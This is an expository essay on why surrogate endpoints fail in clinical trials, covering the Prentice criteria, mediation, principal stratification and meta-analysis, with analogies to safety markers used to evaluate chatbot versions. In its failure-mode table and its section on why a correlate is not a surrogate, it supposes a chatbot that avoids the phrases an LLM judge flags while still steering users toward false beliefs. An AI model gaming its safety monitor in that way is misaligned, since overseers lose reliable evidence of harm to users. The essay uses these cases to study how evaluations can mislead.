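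Among patients who took torcetrapib, those whose HDL rose most had fewer cardiovascular events. Anyone who looked only at treated patients would have concluded that raising HDL protected them. The most likely explanation is that healthier patients responded better to the drug, although the trial doesn't establish this. Patients on torcetrapib whose blood pressure rose least died more often than the others (1.5% against 0.9%), which seems to rule out the rise in blood pressure as the cause of the drug's harm. But this comparison needs the same caution, because patients weren't assigned to the two groups at random and the groups may have differed in many other ways.

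Sodium fluoride failed differently. Doctors had used it for decades to treat osteoporosis because it makes bones denser, and people with denser bones have fewer fractures. In *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues describe a four-year trial in 202 women, all of whom took calcium and half of whom also took fluoride. Fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the lower spine and by 10% to 12% at the hip. But the women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 on placebo, which is unlikely to be chance.

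Fluoride added bone mainly to the spongy tissue inside bones, while density in the hard shaft of the forearm fell by 4%. The new bone may also have been weaker. A density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains, which is a good guide to strength if the bone has grown normally, but not if a drug has changed how it grows. Cochrane's *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density*, a review of the trials, also found that fluoride made spines denser but did not reduce spinal fractures, and that it increased fractures elsewhere.

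A surrogate can also make an effective drug look useless. This nearly happened with interferon gamma, a treatment for chronic granulomatous disease. People with this inherited disorder get repeated dangerous infections because their white blood cells make too little superoxide, a chemical that kills microbes. In the laboratory, interferon gamma increased superoxide production in cells from some patients, so superoxide seemed the natural thing to measure. Fleming and Powers write that the trial's designers seriously considered using it and a related test of bacterial killing as the main outcome, because that would have made a trial in children smaller and shorter.

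*A controlled trial of interferon gamma to prevent infection* (1991) reports that 14 of 63 patients on the drug had a serious infection within a year, compared with 30 of 65 on placebo. The drug group had 20 serious infections in total, and the placebo group had 56. Superoxide production did not change significantly, so a trial that judged the drug by that measure instead of infections would probably have led researchers to reject an effective treatment.

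Doctors still use interferon-gamma without fully understanding it, according to *How I Treat*, a clinical review. *Interferon-gamma 1b-induced gene expression alters neutrophil function* offers a possible explanation of how it works. It reports that the drug changes which genes are active in neutrophils, a common type of white blood cell, and how those cells behave.

### Fleming and DeMets on how surrogates fail

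In 1996 the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four ways a surrogate can fail. Fleming and Powers later illustrated these with more cases and repeated the earlier paper's point that correlating with an outcome does not make a measure a valid surrogate for it.

A surrogate can fail because it is not on the causal path to the harm. Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to pass the virus to their babies if they have few CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. A lot of virus in the blood causes both the low cell count and the transmission. Fleming and Powers reason that a drug that raised the mother's CD4 count late in pregnancy without reducing the virus would not protect the baby from infection.

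Sometimes a disease has several causal paths and the surrogate is on only one of them. A Swedish trial compared two whooping-cough vaccines with a control. One cut cases by 85% and the other by 58%, yet the weaker vaccine produced higher levels of two antibodies that researchers used as leading measures of protection. The better vaccine contained extra components, which probably provoked immune responses that the two antibody tests didn't measure.

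A surrogate may also be insensitive to how a treatment works, as superoxide was to interferon gamma. Or a treatment may cause harm through pathways that don't involve the surrogate. Fleming and Powers think such harm probably explains the results of CAST and possibly those of torcetrapib.

In a trial of 1,233 patients with kidney failure, doctors used a drug to raise hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells. At both the standard and the high dose, patients who reached a higher hematocrit died less often, by about 30% for each ten-point difference. But patients assigned to the high dose had about 30% more deaths and heart attacks, even though that dose did raise hematocrit. The drug increased the risk of blood clots, which hematocrit doesn't measure. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the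 outcomes themselves worse.

Cases don't always fit one category. Torcetrapib may have failed because HDL doesn't protect the heart, because the drug was toxic for unrelated reasons, or both. Fluoride is also hard to classify, because bone density does affect fracture risk, but the drug changed the risk associated with a given density.

Even a surrogate on the causal path to the outcome can mislead if researchers measure it at the wrong time. Clot-dissolving drugs treat heart attacks by restoring blood flow to the heart. In an early trial, the new drug reteplase restored full flow within 60 minutes in 51% of patients, against 37% for the older alteplase, and it was still ahead at 90 minutes. But in a later trial of 15,000 patients, 7.43% of those on reteplase died within 30 days, against 7.22% on alteplase, so the expected advantage did not appear. When researchers went back to the early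 trial, they noticed that reteplase had been behind at 30 minutes, at 27% against 39%, and the first half hour may have mattered most.

### Why blood pressure and HIV viral load did better

These failures are famous partly because they were surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often surrogates fail. Blood pressure is the best example of a surrogate that held up. In June 2005, an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed trials of blood-pressure drugs involving about 500,000 patients in total. Across the trials, drugs that lowered blood pressure more also prevented more heart attacks, strokes and related events, and the relationship was close enough to predict a drug's effect on these events from its effect on blood pressure.

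The analysts needed so many patients because they checked each type of drug separately. Diuretics, beta blockers and the other classes lower blood pressure in different ways, and any of them might have had a hidden harm. The data also came from randomized trials. Records of ordinary patients would have mixed the effects of the drugs with differences between the people who took them.

Even so, blood pressure is a good surrogate only for some outcomes. A drug's effect on blood pressure predicts its effect on strokes very well, on heart attacks and deaths less well, and on heart failure poorly. Asking whether blood pressure is a valid surrogate is therefore useful only if the question names the harm. The same is true of "reality distortion potential", which might predict lasting false beliefs well and hospital admissions hardly at all.

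HIV viral load is the amount of virus in the blood. The virus causes the disease, so a drug that suppresses it acts on the cause rather than on a later symptom. Fleming and Powers therefore prefer viral load to CD4 counts for judging whether a treatment will protect babies from infection, although they would still rather count infected babies. Their preference for viral load holds only if the reduction is large and lasts through pregnancy, birth and breastfeeding.

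They are also cautious about viral load in treatment, classing it as reasonably likely to predict benefit, one grade below blood pressure, and only for large and lasting reductions in some settings. Being on the causal path rules out one kind of failure, but others remain possible. A small or brief drop in the virus may not help the patient, and a low viral load can't show whether a drug is damaging another organ.

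A marker that works for one kind of treatment may not work for another. Changes in cholesterol had predicted the benefits of statins, but Fleming and Powers present torcetrapib, a CETP blocker, as a warning against assuming they would do the same for that class of drugs. Similarly, a company that showed a chat marker to be reliable for changes in safety prompts couldn't assume it would be reliable for a model trained in a new way.

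### How regulators grade surrogates

The FDA distinguishes three grades of surrogate. A *candidate* surrogate is still under evaluation. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong scientific rationale, but too little trial evidence to show that changing it helps patients. A *validated* surrogate has both the rationale and the evidence.

Fleming and Powers use a similar scale, with direct measures of how patients feel, function or survive at the top. Their validated level includes blood pressure and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar that serves as a surrogate for the damage diabetes does to small blood vessels. The bottom level is for measures that are only correlates, such as CD4 counts and prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker for prostate cancer. A correlate can still help a doctor diagnose a disease or judge a patient's prospects, which is similar to using a chat marker to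 warn that a person may be at risk.

A grade applies to a particular disease and class of treatment. For example, the FDA approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone because it lowered HbA1c, but later trials gave evidence that it increased heart disease and deaths. In another large trial, a treatment strategy that cut HbA1c by an extra percentage point also raised mortality. Neither result contradicts the evidence that lowering HbA1c protects small blood vessels, since the harm occurred elsewhere in the body.

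*Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* lists three kinds of evidence that the international body coordinating regulators looks for. The link between surrogate and outcome should be biologically plausible, the surrogate should predict the outcome in studies of patients, and trials should show that treatment effects on the surrogate correspond to effects on the outcome. CAST shows why the third requirement matters. Extra heartbeats met the first two, but the drugs that suppressed them more than doubled the death rate.

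Researchers often don't check whether treatments that improve a stand-in also improve the outcome it represents. *Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Advanced Solid Tumors* (Ciani, Cantrell and Davis, 2014) reviewed 31 analyses of whether the time until a tumour grows can stand in for survival. The analyses pooled cancer trials covering more than 290,000 patients. Ten of the 31 checked only whether the two measures were correlated. Where researchers did compare treatment effects on both, the link was generally weak. By the standards of Germany's health-technology institute, delayed tumour growth had acceptable support as a stand-in only for conventional cell-killing drugs in advanced colorectal and ovarian cancer.

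Regulators sometimes accept weaker evidence on purpose. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit, and the company must then test whether patients benefit. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* that many drugs approved this way never reach full approval after trials with real clinical outcomes. This is a reason for caution, but the share of drugs that fall short is not a failure rate for surrogates, because a drug can also fall short when its confirmatory trial is too small or its maker abandons it.

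Accelerated approval can also make it hard to judge a drug once a harm appears. The FDA approved natalizumab for multiple sclerosis after short trials showed fewer relapses. Doctors later found that it could cause a rare and often fatal brain infection. To weigh that risk, they needed to know whether the drug delayed permanent disability, but the short trials hadn't measured disability. Fleming and Powers see this as a general drawback of surrogates, which allow smaller and shorter trials. Such trials save money and bring useful drugs to patients sooner, but they are also less likely to reveal a rare harm. A chatbot developer who uses a marker to compare two versions for a week likewise gets a faster answer but may miss a rare harm.

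Medicine now has AI-scored surrogates too. Dean and colleagues report that the FDA has accepted an AI system for use in liver disease trials, where it reads patients' tissue samples. They consider such a system sound when it automates a measurement that doctors already trust. They are warier of a model that predicts future illness, such as one that estimates the risk of heart failure from an electrical recording of the heart. However accurate that model is for untreated patients, it can judge a treatment only if the treatment changes the risk through something that shows up in the recording, and nobody can verify this from the recordings alone. Similarly, an LLM judge can detect an effect on the user only if something in the text reflects it.

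The table applies these ways of failing to a new chatbot version that scores better on a marker, except in the case of the insensitive marker, where it scores no better. The right-hand column describes, by analogy, what could happen. Only studies of actual users could show whether it does.

| How the surrogate fails | Medical case | Possible chat-marker equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| It is not on the causal path | CD4 counts and passing HIV to a baby | People who are already becoming psychotic draw more confirming replies from the chatbot. The new version stops confirming, and their illness runs the same course. |
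| The harm has several causes and the surrogate captures one | Antibodies and whooping-cough vaccines | The new version stops confirming delusions but still keeps users talking through the night, and they get worse from lack of sleep. |
| It is insensitive to the treatment's benefit | Superoxide and interferon gamma | The new version agrees with users as often as before but persuades more of them to talk to a relative or doctor. Harm falls and the marker doesn't move. |
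| The treatment does harm of its own | Extra heartbeats in CAST | The new version contradicts users so bluntly that they stop confiding in it and turn to a less careful chatbot. |
| The treatment changes what the surrogate means | Bone density and fluoride | The new version avoids phrases that the judge recognises as confirmation, but its leading questions push users towards the same belief. |
| Researchers measure it at the wrong time | Blood flow and reteplase | The new version does better in the first ten replies, which the developer tests, and no better in the fortieth, when users are most convinced. |

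## What must be true within one experiment for a marker to replace an outcome?

The drugs in CAST suppressed extra heartbeats but raised the death rate, so they must have affected survival by some other route. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, rules out such routes by calling a measure a surrogate only if testing whether an intervention changes the measure is also a valid way to test whether the intervention changes the true outcome.

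Statisticians write the intervention as Z, the marker as S and the true outcome as T. Take an experiment in which a developer randomly gives each user either an old version of a chatbot (Z = 0) or a new one (Z = 1). A detector flags some of the users (S = 1), and researchers later find out which users came to harm (T = 1). Prentice's definition then becomes:

P(S | Z) = P(S) if and only if P(T | Z) = P(T)

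In words, the two versions have the same flag rate exactly when they have the same harm rate. Confirming this directly would take a large number of experiments, as Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) point out in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. Researchers with only one experiment check four criteria instead:

1. The intervention changes the marker: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
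2. The intervention changes the true outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
3. The marker predicts the true outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Among people with the same marker value, the intervention makes no difference to the true outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The first two conditions make the check possible, since without a difference in harm there is nothing for the marker to account for. Almost any sensible marker meets the third. The fourth is the key condition: harm (T) must be independent of the version used (Z), given the marker (S). This means that the risk of harm among flagged users must be the same for both versions, and so must the risk among unflagged users.

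### Halving the flags

The harm rate of either version is a weighted average:

harm rate = share flagged × risk if flagged + share unflagged × risk if unflagged

Under the key condition, each of the two risks is the same for both versions, so the versions can differ in harm only if they differ in the share of users flagged.

Suppose the detector flags 10% of users on the old version, and 4% of flagged users and 1% of unflagged users come to harm. The overall harm rate is 0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 1%, or 1.3%. On the new version, the detector flags only 5% of users. If the criteria hold, the harm rate falls to 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.15%. This fall of 0.15 percentage points equals the five-point drop in the share of users flagged multiplied by the three-point difference in harm rates between flagged and unflagged users.

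Now suppose the new version is also so curt that some users who never trigger a flag give up seeking help, which raises the risk among unflagged users from 1% to 1.4%. The harm rate becomes 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 1.4%, or 1.53%. Harm has risen by more than a sixth although flags have halved. Because 95% of users are unflagged, a rise in their risk from 1% to just 1.16% would be enough to cancel the benefit of fewer flagged users.

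### Why a correlate is not a surrogate

Unflagged users' risk could reach that 1.16% without the new version harming anyone. This would happen if the new version avoided phrases the detector recognises, so that half the users who would have been flagged no longer were, while everyone's risk stayed the same. The 5% of users who lost their flags would still have a 4% risk, but counting them as unflagged would raise the unflagged average to 1.16%. The overall harm rate would stay at 1.3%.

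Flagged users still come to harm more than three times as often as unflagged ones, so a developer who checked only the third criterion would conclude that the marker was working well. Statisticians warn against this mistake when they say that a correlate is not a surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* illustrates this with causal diagrams. In one, a treatment affects survival only through the marker. In another, it affects the marker and survival by separate routes, so its effect on the marker can't be used to infer its effect on survival.

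The torcetrapib case was a warning that a marker may work for one kind of intervention but not another. Prentice's definition accounts for this by applying only to the interventions being compared. In Prentice's example, smoking histories might be a good surrogate for comparing educational programmes to prevent lung cancer, but plainly not for comparing drugs to prevent it.

Whether a flag can replace an outcome also depends on its threshold. Prentice considers a plan to judge breast-cancer screening by the number of advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women with the diagnosis are equally likely to die. These requirements conflict, as they would for chat flags. If a flag means "severe", the unflagged group includes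 moderate cases. A chatbot version that turns severe conversations into moderate ones adds more of these cases to the group, which raises the average risk among unflagged users even if the version makes everyone safer.

A scale with several levels keeps that information but can mislead in another way. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) contains an invented dataset in which a marker has three levels, with risks of 20%, 50% and 80%. The treatment moves many patients out of the middle level, some down and some up. The marker predicts the outcome and the key condition holds exactly, yet 56% of patients have the bad outcome in both groups. This can't happen with a yes-or-no marker, but it could happen with Anthropic's four levels if an update made some moderate conversations mild and others severe.

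Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often markers would qualify. One reason was a large trial in which the intervention improved blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but heart deaths did not fall as expected. Reducing a risk factor may take years to help and may never undo earlier damage, so two people with the same reading today can face different risks. Likewise, a user whose chatbot stopped confirming a delusion last week may be worse off than one whose chatbot never confirmed it.

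### The proportion explained

To verify the key condition, researchers have to show that the intervention has no remaining effect on the outcome once they account for the marker. A small experiment will often miss such an effect even when it exists.

Buyse and Molenberghs give an example from a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 people who were losing their sight. The marker was losing two lines on an eye chart by six months, and the true outcome was losing three lines by one year. The drug turned out to be harmful, as 54% of patients taking it lost three lines, compared with 38% on placebo. Buyse and Molenberghs treat all four criteria as met. But among patients who had not lost two lines by six months, 9 of 40 on the drug went on to lose three lines, compared with 9 of 65 on placebo. The trial was too small to show whether that gap was chance or harm that the marker missed. When Buyse and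 colleagues analysed the same trial using changes in the number of letters read, even the first two criteria failed, because the drug had no statistically significant effect on either the marker or the outcome.

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating how much of the effect the marker accounts for, instead of asking whether it accounts for all of it:

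proportion explained = 1 − (effect on T after adjusting for S) / (total effect on T)

In the chatbot example, the total effect is the difference between the two versions' harm rates. The adjusted effect is the difference that would remain if both versions had the same flag rate, here the new version's 5%. When the criteria hold, the adjusted effect is zero and the proportion explained is 1. When the risk among unflagged users rises to 1.4%, the total effect is +0.23 points and the adjusted effect is 0.95 × 0.4, or +0.38 points. The proportion explained is 1 − 0.38/0.23, or −0.65.

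The table varies the risk among the new version's unflagged users and keeps everything else the same.

| Risk if unflagged, new version | Overall harm | Total effect (points) | Adjusted effect (points) | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1.055% | −0.245 | −0.095 | 0.61 |
| 1.0% | 1.15% | −0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1% | 1.245% | −0.055 | +0.095 | 2.73 |
| 1.4% | 1.53% | +0.23 | +0.38 | −0.65 |

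The proportion stays between 0 and 1 only when the part of the effect that goes through the marker and the part that bypasses it have the same sign. In the third row, they have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so the marker "explains" 273% of a small benefit. If they cancelled exactly, the total effect would be zero and the proportion would be undefined. Proportions above 100% also occur in real data. In two trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, Buyse and colleagues estimated that time to disease progression explained 134% of the effect on survival.

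The number also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the marker. Holding the flag rate at the old version's 10% changes it from −0.65 to −0.57. Freedman and colleagues give a case in which the proportion is 0.50 if the analyst measures effects in log odds and 0.73 if in excess odds. Their procedure would stop before calculating the proportion for the last row of the table, because the new version raises the risk for unflagged users and does not change it for flagged ones, which is strong evidence against the key condition.

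The proportion is also hard to estimate because its denominator is the total effect, so when the total effect is uncertain, the proportion is extremely uncertain. Freedman and colleagues tried their method on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 men followed for about seven years. Heart attacks and deaths from coronary disease affected 8.8% of the men on placebo and 6.9% of those on the drug. Adjusting for cholesterol halved the estimated effect, giving a proportion of 0.50, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91. The drug's effect was about twice its standard error (a measure of uncertainty), which made the trial a success by ordinary standards. Freedman and colleagues conclude that a useful estimate of the proportion needs an effect at least four times its standard error.

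For the fall in harm from 1.3% to 1.15%, that would take about 170,000 users on each version, and researchers would have to learn which of them came to harm. Freedman and colleagues calculated that even if a marker explains the whole effect, an experiment of that precision has about a 92% chance of showing that it explains at least half, but only about a 25% chance of showing that it explains at least three quarters.

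Errors in measuring a marker can also hide how much of an effect it explains. Freedman and colleagues note that one cholesterol reading is a noisy measure of a man's usual level, so adjusting for it would leave some of the drug's effect unexplained even if cholesterol were a perfect surrogate. Similarly, an LLM judge that mislabels conversations would usually make the underlying behaviour look less important than it is.

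If an experiment is large enough to show a clear effect on harm, the developer already knows which version is safer and doesn't need the marker. Validating the marker is therefore useful only if it can replace the outcome in later comparisons. Buyse and Molenberghs suggest reporting the ratio of the two effects, which in the example is 0.15/5, or 0.03 points of harm for each point of flags. But using this ratio to predict the effect of the next update assumes that harm always changes in proportion to flags, and the only evidence for that is a single experiment. *Prentice’s Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm* (Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2004) quotes a later comment by Prentice that an early surrogate gives direct information about a later outcome "only in very special circumstances".

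### The surrogate paradox

The curt chatbot is an instance of the surrogate paradox. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen et al., 2007) introduced the term for cases where improving the marker improves the outcome, yet the intervention still does harm overall. Later papers, such as *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, require only a correlation between marker and outcome. The paradox has three possible sources.

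An intervention has a **direct effect** when it changes the outcome by a route that bypasses the marker, as the curt chatbot did and the drugs in CAST probably did.

**A common cause** produces both the marker and the harm, so the marker predicts harm without causing it, and may even protect against it. Suppose the marker is a user writing to a chatbot about suicide. Distress leads people both to write about suicide and to attempt it, but writing helps somewhat because the chatbot gives them a crisis line.

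Suppose a marker flags users who write about suicide, and 10% of users are distressed, half of whom write about it. Distressed users have an 8% risk of harm if they write about it and a 12% risk if they don't. Among everyone else, 2% write about suicide for other reasons, and the risk is 0.5% whether or not they do. Flagged users then come to harm about five times as often as unflagged ones (6.0% against 1.1%). A new version of the AI that changes the subject whenever a conversation moves toward suicide might halve the share of distressed users who write about it. The share of users flagged would then fall from 6.8% to 4.3%, while the share who come to harm would rise from 1.45% to 1.55%.

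An intervention can improve the marker in people whose risk of harm it doesn't change, and worsen the marker in people whose risk it does change. In the next example, nine in ten users are light users.

| | Light users (90%) | Heavy users (10%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged on the old version | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| Flagged on the new version | 4% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Risk if flagged | 1% | 20% | 4.5% old, 9.6% new |
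| Risk if unflagged | 1% | 5% | 1.4% old, 1.3% new |
| Harm on the old version | 1% | 8% | 1.7% |
| Harm on the new version | 1% | 9.5% | 1.85% |

The new version reduces total flags by 40%, but harm rises. Total flags fall because most users are light users, who get less than half as many flags as before. This prevents no harm, since flags are unrelated to harm in that group. Harm rises because heavy users, who account for nearly all the preventable harm, get 50% more flags, and each extra flag adds 15 points to their risk.

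There is no direct effect here, and the key condition holds among light users and among heavy users. It fails only when the two groups are combined, because heavy users make up a larger share of flagged users on the new version, which doubles the risk among flagged users. A developer who reported flags separately for light and heavy users would notice the problem at once. But the developer may not record the division that matters, such as whether a user has a history of psychosis.

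Ruling out the paradox doesn't require meeting the Prentice criteria in full. Harm can't rise if the new version lowers the flag rate, flagged users have a higher risk than unflagged users, and neither group's risk is higher on the new version than on the old. The curt chatbot fails the last condition among unflagged users, and the chatbot in the table fails it among flagged users. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) points out two limits of such conditions. An intervention can violate them and still be beneficial, like the version that turned severe conversations into moderate ones. Researchers can also check them only in an experiment that measured the true outcome.

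### Mediation and principal stratification

The Prentice criteria describe patterns in data, but different causes can produce the same pattern. If risk rises among unflagged users, the new version may be hurting them, or it may have moved high-risk people into the unflagged group. Two causal approaches are meant to distinguish these possibilities.

Mediation analysis divides the intervention's total effect on harm into an indirect part, which goes through the marker, and a direct part, which doesn't. The indirect part is how much harm would change if users kept the old version but had the marker values the new version would have given them. No user is ever in that situation, so researchers have to estimate the indirect part by comparing people with different marker values. This assumes they have measured every common cause of the marker and the harm.

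Randomly assigning versions doesn't secure that assumption, because nobody randomly assigns the flags. As *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains, adjusting for a marker in the analysis is not equivalent to controlling it by experiment. The version that merely avoided the detector's phrases changed nobody's risk, but a simple mediation calculation would estimate that it prevented 0.15 points of harm through the marker and caused 0.15 points directly. Neither effect would be real, and you couldn't tell that from the flag and harm rates.

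When a marker describes the chatbot's own conduct, developers can set it directly, which heart doctors could not do with their markers. Weilnhammer and colleagues did this in simulated conversations by swapping a concerning reply for a calmer one. A trial that made such swaps at random for real users, and followed them up, would come much closer to testing the marker's own effect. The test would still be imperfect because a calmer reply may also differ in length or warmth. Such a trial would not work for markers of the user's state, such as signs of psychosis, because no one can assign them.

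In 2002, the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed principal stratification, which avoids imagining hybrid versions by grouping people according to what their marker *would* be under each intervention. One group, for example, is users who would be flagged on the old version but not on the new one. The version a user actually gets doesn't change their group, just as it doesn't change their age. Comparing harm between versions is therefore fair within a group, but not when it compares users flagged on one version with users flagged on the other.

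The table shows the four groups, or strata, for the example in which flags fall from 10% to 5%. The last column takes the standard from *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on the difficulty of finding surrogates, and applies it to a marker of harm.

| On the old version | On the new version | Share of users, if flags overlap fully | Share of users, if flags don't overlap | What a good marker should show |
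|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | 5% | 0% | Little or no difference in harm |
| Flagged | Unflagged | 5% | 10% | Less harm on the new version |
| Unflagged | Flagged | 0% | 5% | More harm on the new version |
| Unflagged | Unflagged | 90% | 85% | Little or no difference in harm |

Frangakis and Rubin required that an intervention affect the outcome only in people whose marker it changes. They called this causal necessity, according to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates. The marker in the curt chatbot example fails this requirement, because the chatbot harmed people who were unflagged on both versions.

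Each user gets only one version, so no one can see which stratum a user belongs to. The flag rates alone are compatible with either column of shares and with anything in between. If the intervention never moved the marker the wrong way, the shares would be those for full overlap. Researchers often assume this, but it was false for the heavy users in the earlier example. Even when it is true, an unflagged user on the new version could belong to either of two strata, so estimating the harm in each requires further assumptions.

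Researchers could avoid part of this problem for a chatbot's first reply by sending the same opening message to both versions and scoring both replies. The user then answers only one of them, so the other conversation goes no further.

### Bounding the risk

Since the data don't include everything that matters, some statisticians calculate the best and worst effects on the outcome that are consistent with the data. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) does this for yes-or-no markers and outcomes. The method requires data on the marker and the outcome under the old intervention, data on the marker alone under the new one, and the marker's average causal effect on the outcome. It also assumes that the intervention affects the outcome only through the marker. If even the worst effect is an improvement, the surrogate paradox can't occur.

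When harm is rare, these bounds can be too wide to help. In the first example, suppose the flagged behaviour raises a user's risk by three points on average. The new version could then do anything from lowering the rate of harm by 1.3 points, which would eliminate it, to raising it by 14.6 points. In the worst case, all the old version's flagged users lose their flags and nearly all of them come to harm as a result, while another 5% of users gain flags and also come to harm. That is absurd, but ruling it out requires outside knowledge about how people react to chatbots.

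An intervention can also help on average while harming particular people whose marker improves. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives upper and lower bounds for this problem. By comparing these bounds with a chosen limit, researchers can rule the problem out, establish that it exists, or conclude that the data fit both possibilities.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, build this caution into how the marker is scored. They consider a range of possible relationships between a person's results under one treatment and that same person's results under the other, rather than assuming one, and choose the scoring method that does best in the worst case. If the marker would mislead in that case, the method shrinks the score towards zero, which in effect means ignoring the marker. As a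 result, it sometimes discards a marker that would have been useful.

Hsiao and colleagues address the situation developers are usually in, where one past experiment measured both marker and harm and a new one measured only the marker. They generate hundreds of altered versions of the relationship between marker and outcome in the past experiment, and calculate the new intervention's effect on the outcome under each. They call the share of versions in which the intervention does harm the "resilience probability", which is confusing because a higher value means the paradox is more likely. The result depends heavily on how far the analyst lets the relationship vary, and a single past experiment provides no evidence about that. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) instead estimates the probability of the paradox from several past studies.

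## How can many past experiments show that a marker predicts outcomes?

A ratio from a single experiment, such as 0.03 points of harm for each point of flags, may not hold for the next update. If ten more updates all gave similar ratios, a developer would have some reason to trust it for the following update.

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues developed a method based on this idea in 2000. They called it meta-analytic because it combines many trials. Cancer researchers now treat it as the standard way to test a surrogate.

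### One point per trial

The method has two stages. For each randomized trial, analysts first estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true outcome. They then plot every trial as a point on a graph and fit a line:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + remainder

Trial-level surrogacy is how well an intervention's effect on a marker predicts its effect on the outcome across many interventions. The usual measure is the trial-level R-squared, which is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for. At 1, the effect on the marker predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and at 0 it gives no information about it.

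The individual-level R-squared is the squared correlation between a person's marker and that person's outcome, after removing the effects of the treatment and the trial. Alonso and colleagues explain that predicting a patient's future requires this figure, while predicting what a new treatment will do requires the trial-level R-squared. For chat markers, the individual-level figure matters for warning about a person, and the trial-level figure matters for comparing model versions.

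How well a marker predicts outcomes for people within an experiment implies nothing about how well it predicts effects across experiments, or the reverse. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from the music company Spotify, proves this with two invented cases. In the first, every experiment meets the Prentice criteria exactly, but a higher marker goes with better outcomes in half of the experiments and worse outcomes in the other half. Each experiment would seem to validate the marker, but a change in the marker in the next experiment wouldn't show whether people had benefited. In the second, every intervention moves the marker and the outcome by the same amount, which makes the marker perfect for comparing versions. It would still be useless for warnings, because within each group, people with high markers are no more likely than anyone else to have high outcomes.

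Once analysts have the line, they can use it to predict the outcome effect of a new trial that measured only the surrogate. Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, give the uncertainty that remains even when the line is known perfectly:

variance of the prediction = (1 − trial-level R-squared) × variance of outcome effects between trials

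With an R-squared of 0.7, the typical error is about 55% (√0.3) of what it would be without a surrogate. In practice the error is larger, because analysts estimate the line from a limited number of trials and the new effect on the surrogate from a limited number of people.

The surrogate threshold effect expresses this uncertainty as a number. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the whole prediction interval for the outcome effect lies on the side of benefit. If the threshold for a chat marker were a four-point fall in flags, we could not confidently claim that an update that cut flags by three points had reduced harm. A surrogate can have a high R-squared and still have a threshold that no realistic treatment reaches, usually because there were too few trials to estimate the regression line precisely.

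### Five schizophrenia trials

Molenberghs and colleagues tried the method on five trials that compared the drug risperidone with older antipsychotics. The surrogate was the change in a patient's score on a 30-item symptom scale, and the true outcome was the treating doctor's seven-point rating of how much the patient had improved overall. Both describe the same patient's condition, so this should have been an easy test.

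Treating each of the five trials as one point gave trial-level R-squareds from 0.74 to 0.99, depending on the statistical model. But a line often fits five points well by luck, so Molenberghs and colleagues also grouped the patients by the 176 investigators who treated them and analysed each investigator's patients as a small trial. The R-squared fell to between 0.54 and 0.67, and they concluded that the symptom scale was not a promising surrogate. Some of the more elaborate models still gave 0.99 or above with 176 groups, but those values can't be trusted because the calculations were numerically unstable.

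Splitting trials by investigator leaves some groups with only two patients, so chance dominates the estimated effects in those groups. It also pushes both ratings the same way, because they come from the same people. The lower figures may therefore partly reflect the individual-level R-squared of about 0.5 and be weaker evidence about treatments than they seem. A developer with five tested updates would have the same problem if it split users by country to get more data points. The extra points would also come from the same five updates, just as all the schizophrenia trials tested the same drug.

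### Seventy-five prostate-cancer trials

Men with early prostate cancer often live for many years, so researchers want to judge treatments by an outcome that occurs sooner than death. Gharzai, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Intermediate clinical endpoints for surrogacy in localised prostate cancer*, collected 75 randomized trials with 53,631 patients. They decided in advance to accept a surrogate for survival only if its trial-level R-squared was at least 0.7.

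The threshold effects in the table are hazard ratios, which compare how fast events occur with and without the treatment. A ratio of 0.80 means the event rate at any given time is 20% lower with the treatment. PSA is the blood marker for prostate cancer, and a rise after treatment suggests the cancer has returned.

| Candidate surrogate | Trial-level R-squared (95% interval) | Surrogate threshold effect |
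|---|---|---|
| Time to a PSA relapse | 0.38 (0.11 to 0.64) | 0.31 |
| Time to a local recurrence | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.37) | Could not be calculated |
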